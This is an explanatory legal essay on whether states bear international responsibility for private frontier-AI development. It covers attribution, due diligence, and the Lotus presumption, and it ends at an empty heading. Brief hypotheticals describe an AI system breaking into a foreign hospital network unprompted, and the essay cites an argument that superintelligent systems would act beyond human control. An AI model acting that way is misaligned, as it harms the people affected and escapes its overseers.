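# Whether building a frontier AI system could be an internationally wrongful act

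## What makes a state's conduct internationally wrongful

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has acted unlawfully and what it then owes to others. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The subject is more than a century old, and lawyers have recently begun to apply it to artificial intelligence. Some argue that governments already have a legal duty to restrain the companies trying to build superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Lawyers who argue this must identify which obligation a state would breach by letting a company build superintelligence. No treaty forbids it, so the obligation must come from another source of law.

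As of late 2026, private companies, mainly in the United States and China, build the frontier AI systems, meaning general-purpose systems at or beyond the most capable level of their time. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, name OpenAI and Google on the American side and DeepSeek and Alibaba on the Chinese side, and describe the competition between them as fiercely geopolitical. Two governments therefore hold most of the power to regulate frontier AI development, but the catastrophe that critics fear would also harm other countries. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, object to letting a handful of companies or a few powerful states decide the technology's direction. The government of Kenya or Indonesia cannot inspect or halt a training run in California. It can say that the United States owes it better conduct,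 but to make this a legal claim, it must identify a rule of international law that creates that obligation.

Existing AI instruments provide little basis for finding that a state breaches an international obligation by building a frontier system. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, was the first binding treaty on AI's risks, but as Druzin and colleagues point out, it does not specifically address the risk of human extinction. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI in August 2025, but neither makes law. In mid-2026, the magazine UN Today judged that a binding global regime was not imminent.

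Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have outlined an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt the most dangerous AI development. Under Article I of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, each party would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prohibit and prevent its development by anyone within its jurisdiction. A state cannot breach a draft treaty, but the draft does not prove that existing law lacks such a duty, since states often write down what they already accept as binding.

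### The two-part test

The test for a wrongful act comes from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying and developing international law, adopted in 2001. The General Assembly took note of the Articles and commended them to governments, but states have never turned them into a treaty. They carry weight because international courts and other bodies use them. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) counts 154 instances up to January 2010 in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies had referred to the Articles, their drafts or the Commission's commentary. In a 2007 case against Mexico, an arbitral tribunal described the Articles as partly a development of the law and to a large extent a restatement of custom, but it treated Article 2, which contains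 the test, as customary law.

Under Article 1, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Under Article 2, conduct is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to the state under international law and breaches one of that state's international obligations. The International Court of Justice considered the same two elements in 1980, after militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran. It asked first how far the acts were attributable to Iran, and then whether they were compatible with Iran's international obligations.

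The Articles do not generally require harm or fault as further elements of a wrongful act. The Commission gives the example of a treaty that obliges its parties to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact it is in breach, and no other party has to show a loss. Intention to harm matters only if the particular obligation makes it relevant, as the ban on genocide does. The absence of harm so far therefore does not by itself rule out state responsibility for AI development. Whether something else rules it out depends on the obligation.

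A state can breach an international obligation by failing to act as well as by acting. According to the commentary in the United Nations volume, cases about omissions are at least as numerous as cases about positive acts. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the Court found it sufficient for Albania's responsibility that Albania knew, or must have known, of mines in its territorial waters and did nothing to warn other states. In the Tehran case, the Court held Iran responsible for the inaction of authorities who should have protected the embassy from its attackers. These precedents matter for AI because a government that lets a company train a model is not training the model itself. But an omission is wrongful only if the state had a duty to act.

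An act can be internationally wrongful even if the state's own law permits or requires it, because Article 3 leaves that question to international law alone. The principle goes back at least to 1923, when the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled on Germany's refusal to let the steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal. Germany argued that its neutrality orders forbade the passage, but the Court held that a national order could not prevail over the Treaty of Versailles, which obliged Germany to let the ship through. Likewise, a state that ignores its own AI statute does not wrong another state by that alone.

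Under Article 12, a state breaches an international obligation when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires of it, whatever the obligation's origin or character. The obligation itself has to come from outside the Articles. As the Commission put it, there is "no such thing as a breach of an international obligation in the abstract". Under Article 13, the obligation must also have been in force for that state at the time of the act, so a ban that states sign in 2028 would not by itself make the training runs of 2026 wrongful. Even conduct that does not conform to an obligation may not be wrongful if the state can show one of a short list of justifications, such as consent or necessity.

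### Primary and secondary rules

International lawyers call the rules just described secondary rules. Primary rules set out what states must or must not do, and secondary rules determine when a state has breached a primary rule, who is responsible, and what the consequences are. Roberto Ago, the Italian lawyer who structured the Commission's project, insisted on keeping the two separate.

The house rules of a block of flats illustrate the difference between primary and secondary rules. A ban on noise after eleven at night is a primary rule. The rules that a tenant answers for the guests she invites and must pay for any damage are secondary. Suppose a tenant starts keeping bees on her balcony, which frightens the neighbours. Even if they can prove that the bees are hers and that she was told of the danger, they must still identify a primary rule that the beekeeping breaks. The house rules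 might mention bees, or they might contain a general duty not to endanger the neighbours, in which case the dispute will be about how dangerous bees are.

Legal writing on AI does not always keep to this division. Sayapin (2026) argues in *International Law for a Fragile World* that AI changes the conditions in which harm occurs and in which responsibility for it can be attributed. That may well be right, but it mostly concerns secondary rules, and solving the attribution problem would not create a duty that did not already exist.

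State responsibility can arise well before anyone uses an AI system. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (Boutin, 2023) argues that a state incurs responsibility if it fails to ensure that developers build its military AI in compliance with its international obligations. This argument works because a body of primary rules, above all the laws of war, already applies to military systems. No such body of rules obviously applies to a general-purpose model that a private firm trains for paying customers, so it is harder to identify an international obligation that building one would breach.

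### Where an obligation could come from

International law has no legislature, so a primary rule must come from one of a few recognised sources. Treaties bind the states that join them. Customary international law is unwritten and arises from the general practice of states when they believe that the practice is legally required or allowed. This belief is called *opinio juris*, and without it even a uniform practice does not create law. General principles are broader propositions that apply within the international legal order, and lawyers disagree about how far they can support an obligation on their own. A state can also bind itself by its own declaration, as France did when it undertook to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

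The source of an international obligation makes no difference to whether a state is responsible for breaching it. According to the Commission's commentary in the United Nations volume, a single general regime covers obligations from every source, and there is no limit in advance on the subjects about which states may take on obligations. A rule can apply to AI without mentioning it. A customary rule about cross-border harm could be the basis for responsibility just as a treaty on superintelligence could, provided that it covers the conduct in question.

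Most of the legal argument about superintelligence takes this route. Druzin and colleagues combine two existing norms, the precautionary principle and the right to life in human rights law. Under the precautionary principle, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They treat it as a general principle of international law, read it into the right to life, and conclude that states have a positive obligation to regulate AI development against the risk of extinction. Each step is open to dispute, but the form of the argument is correct because Druzin and colleagues identify an obligation and its source.

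Climate law offers some support here. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, delivered its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States' legal obligations*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, reports that the Court found states must protect the climate system, including by regulating private actors, and that these duties arise under other sources of law as well as the climate treaties. So general law can require a government to restrain private businesses. The analogy is clearly imperfect because superintelligence lacks the dedicated treaties and decades of agreed science that exist for the climate.

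### Conduct, result and due diligence

An obligation of result requires a state to bring about an outcome, while an obligation of conduct requires it to make a proper effort, so a state that has made the effort is not in breach of the second kind even if the outcome is bad. In 1988, in a case about demonstrations in Austria, the European Court of Human Rights held that governments must take reasonable and appropriate measures to enable lawful demonstrations to proceed peacefully, but cannot absolutely guarantee that they will.

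The distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result is not always clear. *Colozza v. Italy* (1985) concerned a man whom an Italian court had sentenced to six years in prison although he had no actual notice of the trial. The European Court treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result, but decided the case by examining what more Italy could have done, which is how one judges compliance with an obligation of conduct. The Commission concluded that the distinction may help determine when a breach has occurred but has no specific consequences under the Articles.

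Under Article 14, a state breaches an obligation to prevent a given event when the event occurs. If that were the only kind of duty a state owed over AI, other states could not complain of a breach until the disaster had happened, which would be too late if the disaster were human extinction. If the duty is instead to put certain safeguards in place, a state could breach it as soon as it failed to do so, even if the AI system was unfinished. Which kind of duty applies depends on the wording and interpretation of the primary rule.

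Due diligence is the usual standard for obligations of conduct. It requires a state to take the measures reasonably expected of it, whether or not they succeed. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reduces due diligence in practice to two conditions: the state has power over the source of the risk, and it knows of the risk or should anticipate it. The International Court of Justice held in *Corfu Channel* that the presence of a danger on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of it. A frontier AI developer's home government seems to meet the first condition easily, since it can license the company or close it. The second is more open to dispute, because it depends on what a government ought to conclude when experts disagree.

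Lawyers have not settled what due diligence is. UNIDIR finds at least three views in modern doctrine, which treat it as a principle of international law, a stand-alone obligation, or a standard of conduct attached to some other duty. It is conventionally understood as part of primary rules, according to Mackenzie-Gray Scott's *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law* (2021). The Articles on State Responsibility contain no provision on it. The International Law Commission took up the topic in 2025, and the first report by its Special Rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, is dated March 2026.

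That July, Commission member Oyarzábal (2026) responded in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, agreeing with Ridings that it was too early to say categorically whether due diligence is a primary obligation or a secondary rule. But he suggested that a workable arrangement for environmental harm would rest on a broad rule against states allowing harmful activities within their jurisdiction or control. The duty to prevent significant cross-border harm would elaborate that rule, and due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied.

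If due diligence is a free-standing obligation, a government's carelessness about a dangerous AI laboratory might itself be a breach. On Oyarzábal's account, the accuser would also have to identify what the government was supposed to be diligent about and show that a primary rule required that diligence. His account seems safer to assume for now, if only because most states that addressed the point in the climate proceedings linked due diligence to primary obligations in some way.

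### Company L, State A and State B

Suppose Company L, a private firm in State A, trains ever stronger AI systems and hopes to reach superintelligence. State A's law allows this, and L complies with it fully. State B has no comparable company. Its government believes L's work endangers B's population and asks State A to stop the work, but State A refuses. No AI treaty binds either state, and so far none of L's systems has harmed anyone in B.

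Under Article 3, State A cannot defend itself by relying on its own law. B might argue that building the system is itself wrongful. It would then have to identify a rule against building such systems and show that L's conduct counts as State A's own, which is the exception for a private firm. B might instead complain that State A has failed to regulate L. Attribution is then easy, since a legislature and a regulator are plainly parts of the state, but B has to identify a duty to regulate and show that State A's measures fell short of it.

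If one of L's finished systems breaks into B's hospital network, B can now show actual harm and argue about what State A knew and could have done beforehand. The harm does not prove a breach, because a state that owes only due diligence may have met that duty even though the harm occurred. Even a breach connected with the intrusion would not establish that L's training runs had been unlawful from the start.

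State B has a practical reason to determine whether State A has breached an obligation before responding. An injured state may take countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be unlawful, to make the wrongdoer comply. If State B stops performing a trade treaty to put pressure on State A, but State A had breached nothing, State B has itself committed a wrongful act.

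## When a private AI company's work counts as the state's own

State B's claim that building the system is itself wrongful depends on treating Company L's work as State A's conduct. International law does not make a state answer for everything its citizens and companies do. The International Law Commission's commentary on the Articles on State Responsibility gives two reasons: a state should answer for what it does as an organisation, and the law should respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The rule is at least a century old. In 1923, several members of an international commission marking out the Greek-Albanian border were murdered on Greek territory. The League of Nations consulted a panel of jurists, which replied in early 1924 that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and bring the killers to justice.

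The Articles list the only grounds on which conduct counts as a state's, unless that state has specifically undertaken to answer for more. The grounds that could cover an AI company are in Articles 4, 5, 8 and 11.

### State organs and public powers

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of all its organs, including its legislature, courts, ministries and local officials, even when a federal constitution leaves the subject to the provinces. In 1999 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, and added that the Governor of Arizona had to act in conformity with the country's international undertakings. By the same reasoning, whatever California's authorities do or fail to do about AI companies counts as conduct of the United States.

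A state's informal conduct also counts as its own. The commentary treats "administrative guidance" to private firms as clearly attributable to the state, and cites a 1988 trade dispute over Japanese semiconductors. If a minister in State A quietly urges L to train faster, the urging is State A's act, but L's decision to follow the advice is not.

A private company is not normally a state organ, because the state's law does not make it one. But a state cannot avoid responsibility by acting through a body that is private only in name. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the ICJ (2007) held that a body can be equated with an organ if it acts in "complete dependence" on the state and is merely its instrument. Bosnia had accused Serbia of responsibility for the massacres that Bosnian Serb forces committed at Srebrenica in July 1995. The government in Belgrade paid some of those forces' officers, and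 the Court accepted that the Bosnian Serbs could not have conducted their most significant operations without its support. The Court still found that they were not completely dependent, partly because their leaders had shown some real independence by disagreeing with Belgrade over strategy. A frontier developer with its own shareholders, customers and research plans is much further from complete dependence than they were.

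Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security company that guards prisoners or an airline that carries out immigration checks. Only what they do under that authority counts as the state's conduct. For example, if a railway company has police powers, the arrests it makes under those powers are acts of the state, but its ticket sales are not.

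Training a model for paying customers looks much more like selling tickets than exercising public authority. State B could reply that developing superintelligence is governmental by nature because its consequences would be so great, and under the commentary, what counts as governmental does depend partly on a society's history and traditions. But Article 5 applies only if State A's law specifically gives the company public authority. A general permission to do business is not enough, and the Commission called the category narrow.

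### Effective control and overall control

Article 8 gives State B its best chance of attributing a private laboratory's work to State A. It covers people who are in fact acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when they carry out the conduct. Any one of the three is enough.

The ICJ addressed how much control attribution requires in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, a rebel force that the United States supported. In its 1986 judgment, the Court held the United States responsible for its own support of the rebels but declined to attribute everything they did to the United States. Neither heavy subsidies nor general control over a highly dependent force was enough. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed violations.

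In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić. The chamber had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Belgrade. It held that "overall control" was enough for an organised military group. The state must have a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military actions, as well as financing or equipping it, but it does not have to order each operation. The key passages are in *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, an entry in the case-law database of the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor.

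The chamber applied overall control only to armed forces, militias and paramilitary units. For a private individual, or a group that is not militarily organised, it required specific instructions to commit the act or public approval of the act afterwards. State B might want to apply overall control to Company L, since a company also has a hierarchy and its staff generally do what the management decides. This is much like the chamber's own reasoning on why organised groups differ from individuals. But L is not militarily organised, so even under this looser test State A would not be responsible for L's research merely because it funded the work and helped to plan it.

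The ICJ rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in 2007. It observed that the tribunal in Tadić tried individuals and had not needed to decide when states are responsible. It also thought the test stretched the connection between a state and the conduct "almost to breaking point", because a state is responsible only for its own conduct. Defenders of the Tadić judgment reply that the tribunal had expressly drawn its test from the general rules on state responsibility. The ICJ's view is the safer guide for a dispute between State A and State B, because the ICJ decides such disputes when states accept its jurisdiction.

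Bosnia had also argued that, because genocide can consist of many separate acts, the Court should look at Belgrade's control over the whole campaign. The Court refused, holding that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrong unless a special rule clearly says so. If an accusation of genocide did not lower the threshold, a risk of human extinction from superintelligence presumably would not either.

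So State B would have to show that State A controlled the specific conduct at issue. For an AI developer, that conduct would probably be a particular training run or the decision to pursue a particular capability. The leading cases concern armed groups, and it is far from clear how a court would divide a research programme into operations.

### Adopting the conduct afterwards

Article 11 covers conduct that was private when it happened but that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The classic example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by militants on 4 November 1979. Three days earlier, Ayatollah Khomeini had publicly urged students to expand their attacks against the United States and Israel, and he reportedly telephoned the militants on the evening of the attack to congratulate them. The ICJ (1980) held that neither fact made the attack an act of Iran. The appeal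 was too general to count as authorising that specific operation, and the congratulations could not change the character of an attack that the militants had begun independently.

Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue until it had put enough pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities complied. In the passage that the International Law Commission quotes, the Court found that their approval of the occupation and the decision to prolong it had turned its continuation into an act of the Iranian state.

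The Commission required a state to clearly and unequivocally adopt the conduct as its own. Verbal approval is not enough, since governments endorse many things without accepting responsibility for them. State A's president is probably only offering praise when he or she calls L's newest model a national triumph. But if State A takes over the project by decree and orders the training to continue, it has adopted the work from then on. It may also have adopted the earlier work, because the Commission saw good reason to give an unqualified adoption retroactive effect.

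### Five versions of Company L

Of the five versions below, only the national project makes L's work as a whole attributable to State A. Government contracts and state shareholdings can make parts of it attributable, depending on how State A uses them. If L is unregulated or merely holds a licence, its work is not attributable under any of the tests.

**Unregulated.** State A has no AI law, so L can train whatever it likes. The lack of a law is State A's own omission, but the training is not State A's act. The United States moved towards this scenario in January 2025, when President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs to the government. In July 2025 the White House published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*. Such encouragement does not make the companies' work attributable to the state either. If Khomeini's call to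 students was too general to authorise the seizure of the embassy, a call for an industry to win a race is too general to authorise a particular training run. The run would be attributable to State A if State A had instructed L to carry it out.

**Licensed.** State A now requires L to obtain a permit. The permit is an act of State A, and State B may be able to complain about the decision to grant it, but L's training remains private conduct. China has a similar requirement for releasing models, under which providers of many public generative AI services must pass a security assessment and register before they launch. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require a licence to train. State A would be responsible for L's conduct under Article 5 only if its law gave L a public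 power, such as inspecting other laboratories and shutting them down. Even then, State A would be responsible for the inspections and closures but not for L's work on its own models.

In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI uses for national security. Funding on this scale does not make the companies' research attributable to the United States. The Nicaraguan contras depended far more heavily on American subsidies, and the ICJ still refused to attribute their conduct as a whole to the United States.

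Whether L's work counts as State A's depends on what the contract requires. If State A buys access to a model that L was building anyway, building it remains L's own conduct. But if State A pays L to train a specified system to a specified level of capability, L is acting on State A's instructions and Article 8 applies to that work. Article 8 would not cover a separate project that L paid for with the profits. A state that gives a private firm lawful instructions also does not generally assume the risk that the firm will carry them out in a way that breaches international law.

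Suppose State A buys a third of L's shares. According to the Commission's commentary, international law generally respects the separateness of companies, and a company's conduct is not attributable to a state merely because the state owns it. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal accordingly declined to attribute to Iran a state-owned oil company's conduct that had in effect seized private property, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, the tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to Iran because the state had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result.

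Attribution therefore depends on whether State A has used its shares to make L pursue superintelligence. In March 2025, funds owned by the city of Hangzhou invested in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer. That investment alone does not make Zhipu's models the work of China. In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, which makes chips rather than frontier models. Intel announced that the government would have no seat on its board, and such a passive shareholder is poorly placed to direct the company.

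State A might run L as a national project. If it moves L's staff into a ministry, Article 4 treats everything they do in their official capacity as State A's conduct, including work for commercial customers. If L keeps its name and legal personality but officials choose its goals and order its training runs, Article 8 attributes those runs to State A. If L has no real independence left, it may count as an organ of State A despite its private form.

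The closest American arrangement is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. It directs the Department of Energy to build a platform for training scientific AI models, using the national laboratories' data and computers. The department's own decisions are acts of the United States. But contractors operate almost all of those laboratories, so whether work done there counts as the state's own would probably also depend on the contractor's legal powers and the department's instructions.

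A national project also makes it easier to attribute harm by a finished system to the state, though lawyers disagree about why. Suppose State A's system breaks into a hospital network in State B without anyone ordering it to. Some lawyers think attribution is straightforward, because whatever a state organ does in its official capacity is attributable to the state, whether or not it uses AI. Boutin, who writes about military AI, objects that the law of state responsibility presupposes human conduct, and that an operator with no real influence over a system may not have contributed any. She would trace the harm to earlier human choices, such as deploying the system without checking its reliability. This problem hardly arises when the act in question is building the system, because people decide to build it, even if other AI systems write much of the code.

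### Attribution without a breach, and a breach without attribution

Even if State B proves that L is a national project in every respect, and therefore that State A is building the system, it would still need a primary rule against building superintelligence to show that State A is acting unlawfully. The International Law Commission explicitly treats attribution as separate from legality. In September 2025, for example, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an openly available language model. The work of these public bodies is probably attributable to Switzerland, but nobody would conclude from this that Switzerland had wronged France. Likewise, a state that adopts private conduct under Article 11 is judged only against its own international obligations.

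State A can also be in breach even if none of L's conduct is attributable to it. In the Tehran case, the initial attack was not Iran's act, but the ICJ held Iran responsible for its authorities' inaction, because treaties and general international law obliged it to protect the embassy. Iran had already shown that it could do so. In February 1979 a government detachment quickly freed the same embassy from armed attackers, and three days before the November attack the police protected it from a large crowd.

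The Srebrenica judgment followed the same pattern. The ICJ did not attribute the massacres to Serbia, but it found that the authorities in Belgrade had influence over the killers, must have been aware of a serious risk of genocide, and took no steps to prevent it. Serbia had therefore breached its own obligation under the Genocide Convention.

This model is more promising for State B because it does not have to prove who controls L. It would still have to show that states have a duty to regulate private AI developers, and the judgment does not establish one. The Court confined itself to the Genocide Convention and expressly declined to say whether states have a general obligation to prevent others from violating international law. The most likely source of the duty is the customary obligation to prevent cross-border harm.

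### How space law deals with private companies

States can agree on a stricter rule, as they did for outer space. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out. It also requires the appropriate state to authorise private activities and supervise them continuously.

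*129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), by the space lawyer Jack Wright Nelson, traces the wording to a Soviet draft. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban private space activity entirely. It failed, but it secured a text under which states would answer for their companies. On the traditional reading, which state practice supports, a state is responsible for a private launch much as it is for its own. If a treaty applied the same rule to AI, State A would answer for Company L in all five versions, so the differences between them would hardly matter.

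Some scholars read Article VI more narrowly. Curtis Schmeichel argues that "national activities" means activities of the nation, so a company's conduct counts only if the ordinary rules attribute it to the state. Steven Bartz adds that the phrase appears only in the article's first sentence, and that states need only authorise and supervise private ventures. One objection is that, on this reading, the treaty's other rules might not apply to most of what happens in space, since companies now carry out about 70 per cent of launches.

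Nelson thinks the two readings would usually lead to the same result. A state cannot lawfully authorise a company to do what the treaty forbids the state itself to do, such as testing weapons on the Moon, and if it fails to notice the tests, it has probably failed to supervise the company. He also suggests that authorising and supervising a company could itself make the company's conduct attributable to the state. That is doubtful under the general rules, because the Commission did not consider it enough under Article 5 that a state permits an activity as part of general regulation.

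Even an AI equivalent of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would settle only who is responsible for a company's work. A weapons test on the Moon is unlawful because Article IV of that treaty forbids it, and an AI treaty would need its own prohibition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty contains one, and it covers private companies by requiring states to prohibit and prevent the banned work. If L built superintelligence in breach of the ban, State B could therefore complain that State A failed to stop it, without having to show that L's work was State A's own.

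## Whether any existing rule forbids the building itself

No treaty banning superintelligence is in force, so State B has to look for a ban in unwritten law. Most international lawyers would say that State B must point to a rule forbidding Company L's work, and that State A does not need to point to one permitting it. They would cite the 1927 Lotus judgment, which concerned a collision at sea.

### The Lotus presumption

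In August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* ran into a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and prosecuted him for involuntary manslaughter. France objected that Turkey needed a basis for jurisdiction that international law recognised. Turkey answered that it could try him as long as doing so did not conflict with a principle of international law. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the ICJ.

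The Court ruled for Turkey in September 1927. It reasoned that states are independent and that the rules binding them come from their own free will, which they express in treaties or in usages they generally accept as law. It concluded: "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed." The Court then looked for a rule that would have prevented Turkey from prosecuting Demons and found none.

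On this approach, State A needs no permission from international law to let L train a model. But the Court also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule allows it, so a state acting abroad must identify such a rule. Training a model in State A's own data centres exercises no power in State B. If State A sent the finished system into State B's networks, it could not rely on the absence of a prohibition in the same way. The Court also said that a prohibition might emerge from closely analogous precedents, which gives State B some room to argue that the training itself is prohibited.

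States later reversed the result by treaty. Under the High Seas Convention of 1958, and now the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the accused officer's own state may prosecute after such a collision. Under the presumption, states that dislike a freedom are meant to negotiate a rule to end it, as they did here.

### Armaments and nuclear weapons

The International Court of Justice took a similar view of weapons in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had called Nicaragua's military build-up excessive and treated it as proof of aggressive intent. The Court declined to assess the claim because no rule limits the level of a sovereign state's armaments unless that state has accepted one, "by treaty or otherwise". It said this applied to all states without exception.

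If a state may build as many tanks as it likes, it would be odd if it needed permission to build a general-purpose AI system. But the Court was thinking of arms that a government commands. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligent systems would be agents pursuing their own objectives, with no human in control of their actions. If he is right, the armaments passage fits them badly and State A loses a helpful precedent, but State B still has no rule to rely on.

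Calling L's project an unfriendly act would not help State B much either. Nicaragua argued that a treaty of friendship obliged the United States to abstain from unfriendly acts in general, and the Court replied that state practice did not clearly support such a broad duty in customary law.

The closest precedent is the Court's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had asked whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Some states objected to the word "permitted". They cited the *Lotus* judgment and the armaments passage to argue that a state was free to act unless someone could show a prohibition. The Court saw no need to settle the point because the burden of proof made little difference. The nuclear powers before it accepted, or at least did not dispute, that the law of war restricted them.

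The Court then looked for a ban and found that states had usually outlawed weapons of mass destruction through treaties on particular types, such as biological and chemical weapons, but that no treaty outlawed nuclear weapons in general. Treaties on nuclear testing, possession and nuclear-free zones reflected growing concern, and the Court thought they might foreshadow a general prohibition but did not amount to one.

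On customary law, opponents of nuclear weapons pointed out that nobody had used them since 1945. The nuclear powers replied that they had kept the weapons in reserve throughout, as their policy of deterrence required. The General Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal, but substantial numbers of states had voted against or abstained. The Court saw the beginnings of an *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice, but thought that strong adherence to deterrence was hindering its development.

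By eleven votes to three, the judges found no comprehensive and universal prohibition of nuclear weapons as such. They agreed unanimously that nothing specifically authorised the threat or use of them. The remaining limits came from general law, and on these the Court split seven to seven. By the President's casting vote, it concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to the law of war, but that it could not say definitively whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake.

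Most of this is discouraging for State B. The destructive power of nuclear weapons was not in doubt, yet five decades of resolutions had not produced a specific ban. The opinion also concerned the threat and use of the weapons, and the General Assembly had not asked whether making them was unlawful. The judges did agree that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the talks to a conclusion. But they drew that duty mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and states have concluded no comparable treaty for AI. More helpfully for State B, the opinion shows that general rules can cover a new technology without naming it, a point that an article in Just Security also makes about AI.

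### Kosovo and the objections to the presumption

In 2010 the ICJ again distinguished between what the law forbids and what it authorises. The General Assembly had asked whether Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia was "in accordance with international law", which the Court took to mean whether international law prohibited the declaration. By ten votes to four, it held that the declaration had violated no rule. It added that an act can violate no rule without being the exercise of a right. The same may well apply to State A. If no rule forbids L's work, State A does no wrong by allowing it, but that gives it no right to other countries' chips or cooperation.

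Judge Bruno Simma voted with the majority but criticised its reasoning as "an old, tired view of international law". He thought the Court should have considered that the law might be deliberately neutral about an act, or merely tolerate it. His point matters if State A wants to claim that international law approves of its policy. It does not help State B, because conduct that the law merely tolerates is not a breach.

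Other critics think the *Lotus* judgment is too weak an authority to rely on so heavily. Moore noted in *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* that the judges had split six to six and that the President's vote had decided the case. But Moore dissented only because the prosecution was connected with an article of the Turkish penal code that claimed jurisdiction over crimes committed abroad against Turks. He agreed with the majority on the main point, so seven of the twelve judges rejected France's claim.

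*Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* derives the limits on a state's criminal law from the independence of states, as a logical principle that needs no support from custom. If this method is right, State B might not need to prove a customary rule against building superintelligence. It could argue that each state's independence already implies a limit on what the others may do.

Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen took up this kind of argument in his dissent from the nuclear weapons opinion. He pointed out that the judges of 1927 were not thinking of a world in which a single state could wipe out itself and every other state. They had described international law as regulating relations between coexisting independent communities. In his view, states' freedom to act rested on that coexistence, so it could not include a freedom to destroy it.

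Critics who believe that superintelligence could kill everyone will find this persuasive, and it is probably State B's best reply to the *Lotus* presumption. But it depends on showing that L's work would have that effect, which State A will dispute. The majority in 1996 did not adopt Shahabuddeen's reasoning even for nuclear weapons, whose destructive power was proven. In a separate opinion, Judge Gilbert Guillaume restated the traditional position that states remain free to act where the law is silent. Shahabuddeen was also writing about the use of nuclear weapons, which differs from training a model because an unfinished AI system has not destroyed anything.

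### How a customary ban would form

A specific ban on superintelligence could still arise in custom if states developed both a general practice and *opinio juris*, the two requirements that the International Law Commission restated in its 2018 conclusions. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not have lasted any particular length of time. It consists mainly of what states do through their governments, legislatures and courts, and it can include official statements as well as physical acts.

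Not doing something can also be practice, but only in limited circumstances. In the *Lotus* case, France pointed out that states had rarely prosecuted foreign officers after collisions at sea. The Court replied that this showed only that states had abstained, and that a custom would require them to have felt a duty to abstain. Most countries today are not building frontier AI systems, and most of them lack the chips and the money to do so. Their restraint is not evidence of a ban unless they say the law requires it. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice said it could not ascribe to states legal views they had not themselves expressed.

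Some states' practice matters more than others'. In a 1969 dispute over the North Sea continental shelf, the ICJ looked for extensive and virtually uniform practice that included the states whose interests were specially affected. For frontier AI, these would seem to be the United States and China, whose companies build the systems. Shahabuddeen objected to treating only the nuclear powers as specially affected by nuclear weapons, arguing that a weapon that could annihilate mankind specially affects every state. Kenya and Indonesia could likewise be considered specially affected by superintelligence. But the United States and China would still be specially affected too, and a ban that both of them ignored would hardly be a general practice.

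A state can also avoid being bound by a customary rule if it objects while the rule is still forming. Under the Commission's conclusions, such a persistent objector must state its opposition clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it. In 1951 the ICJ held that a supposed ten-mile limit on the width of closed bays could not in any case bind Norway, which had always resisted attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast. Objecting does not exempt a state from the few peremptory norms from which no state may depart, such as the ban on genocide. A customary ban on superintelligence could therefore, in principle, bind most of the world but not the country where much of the work takes place, if that country had persistently objected.

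### What states did and said in 2025 and 2026

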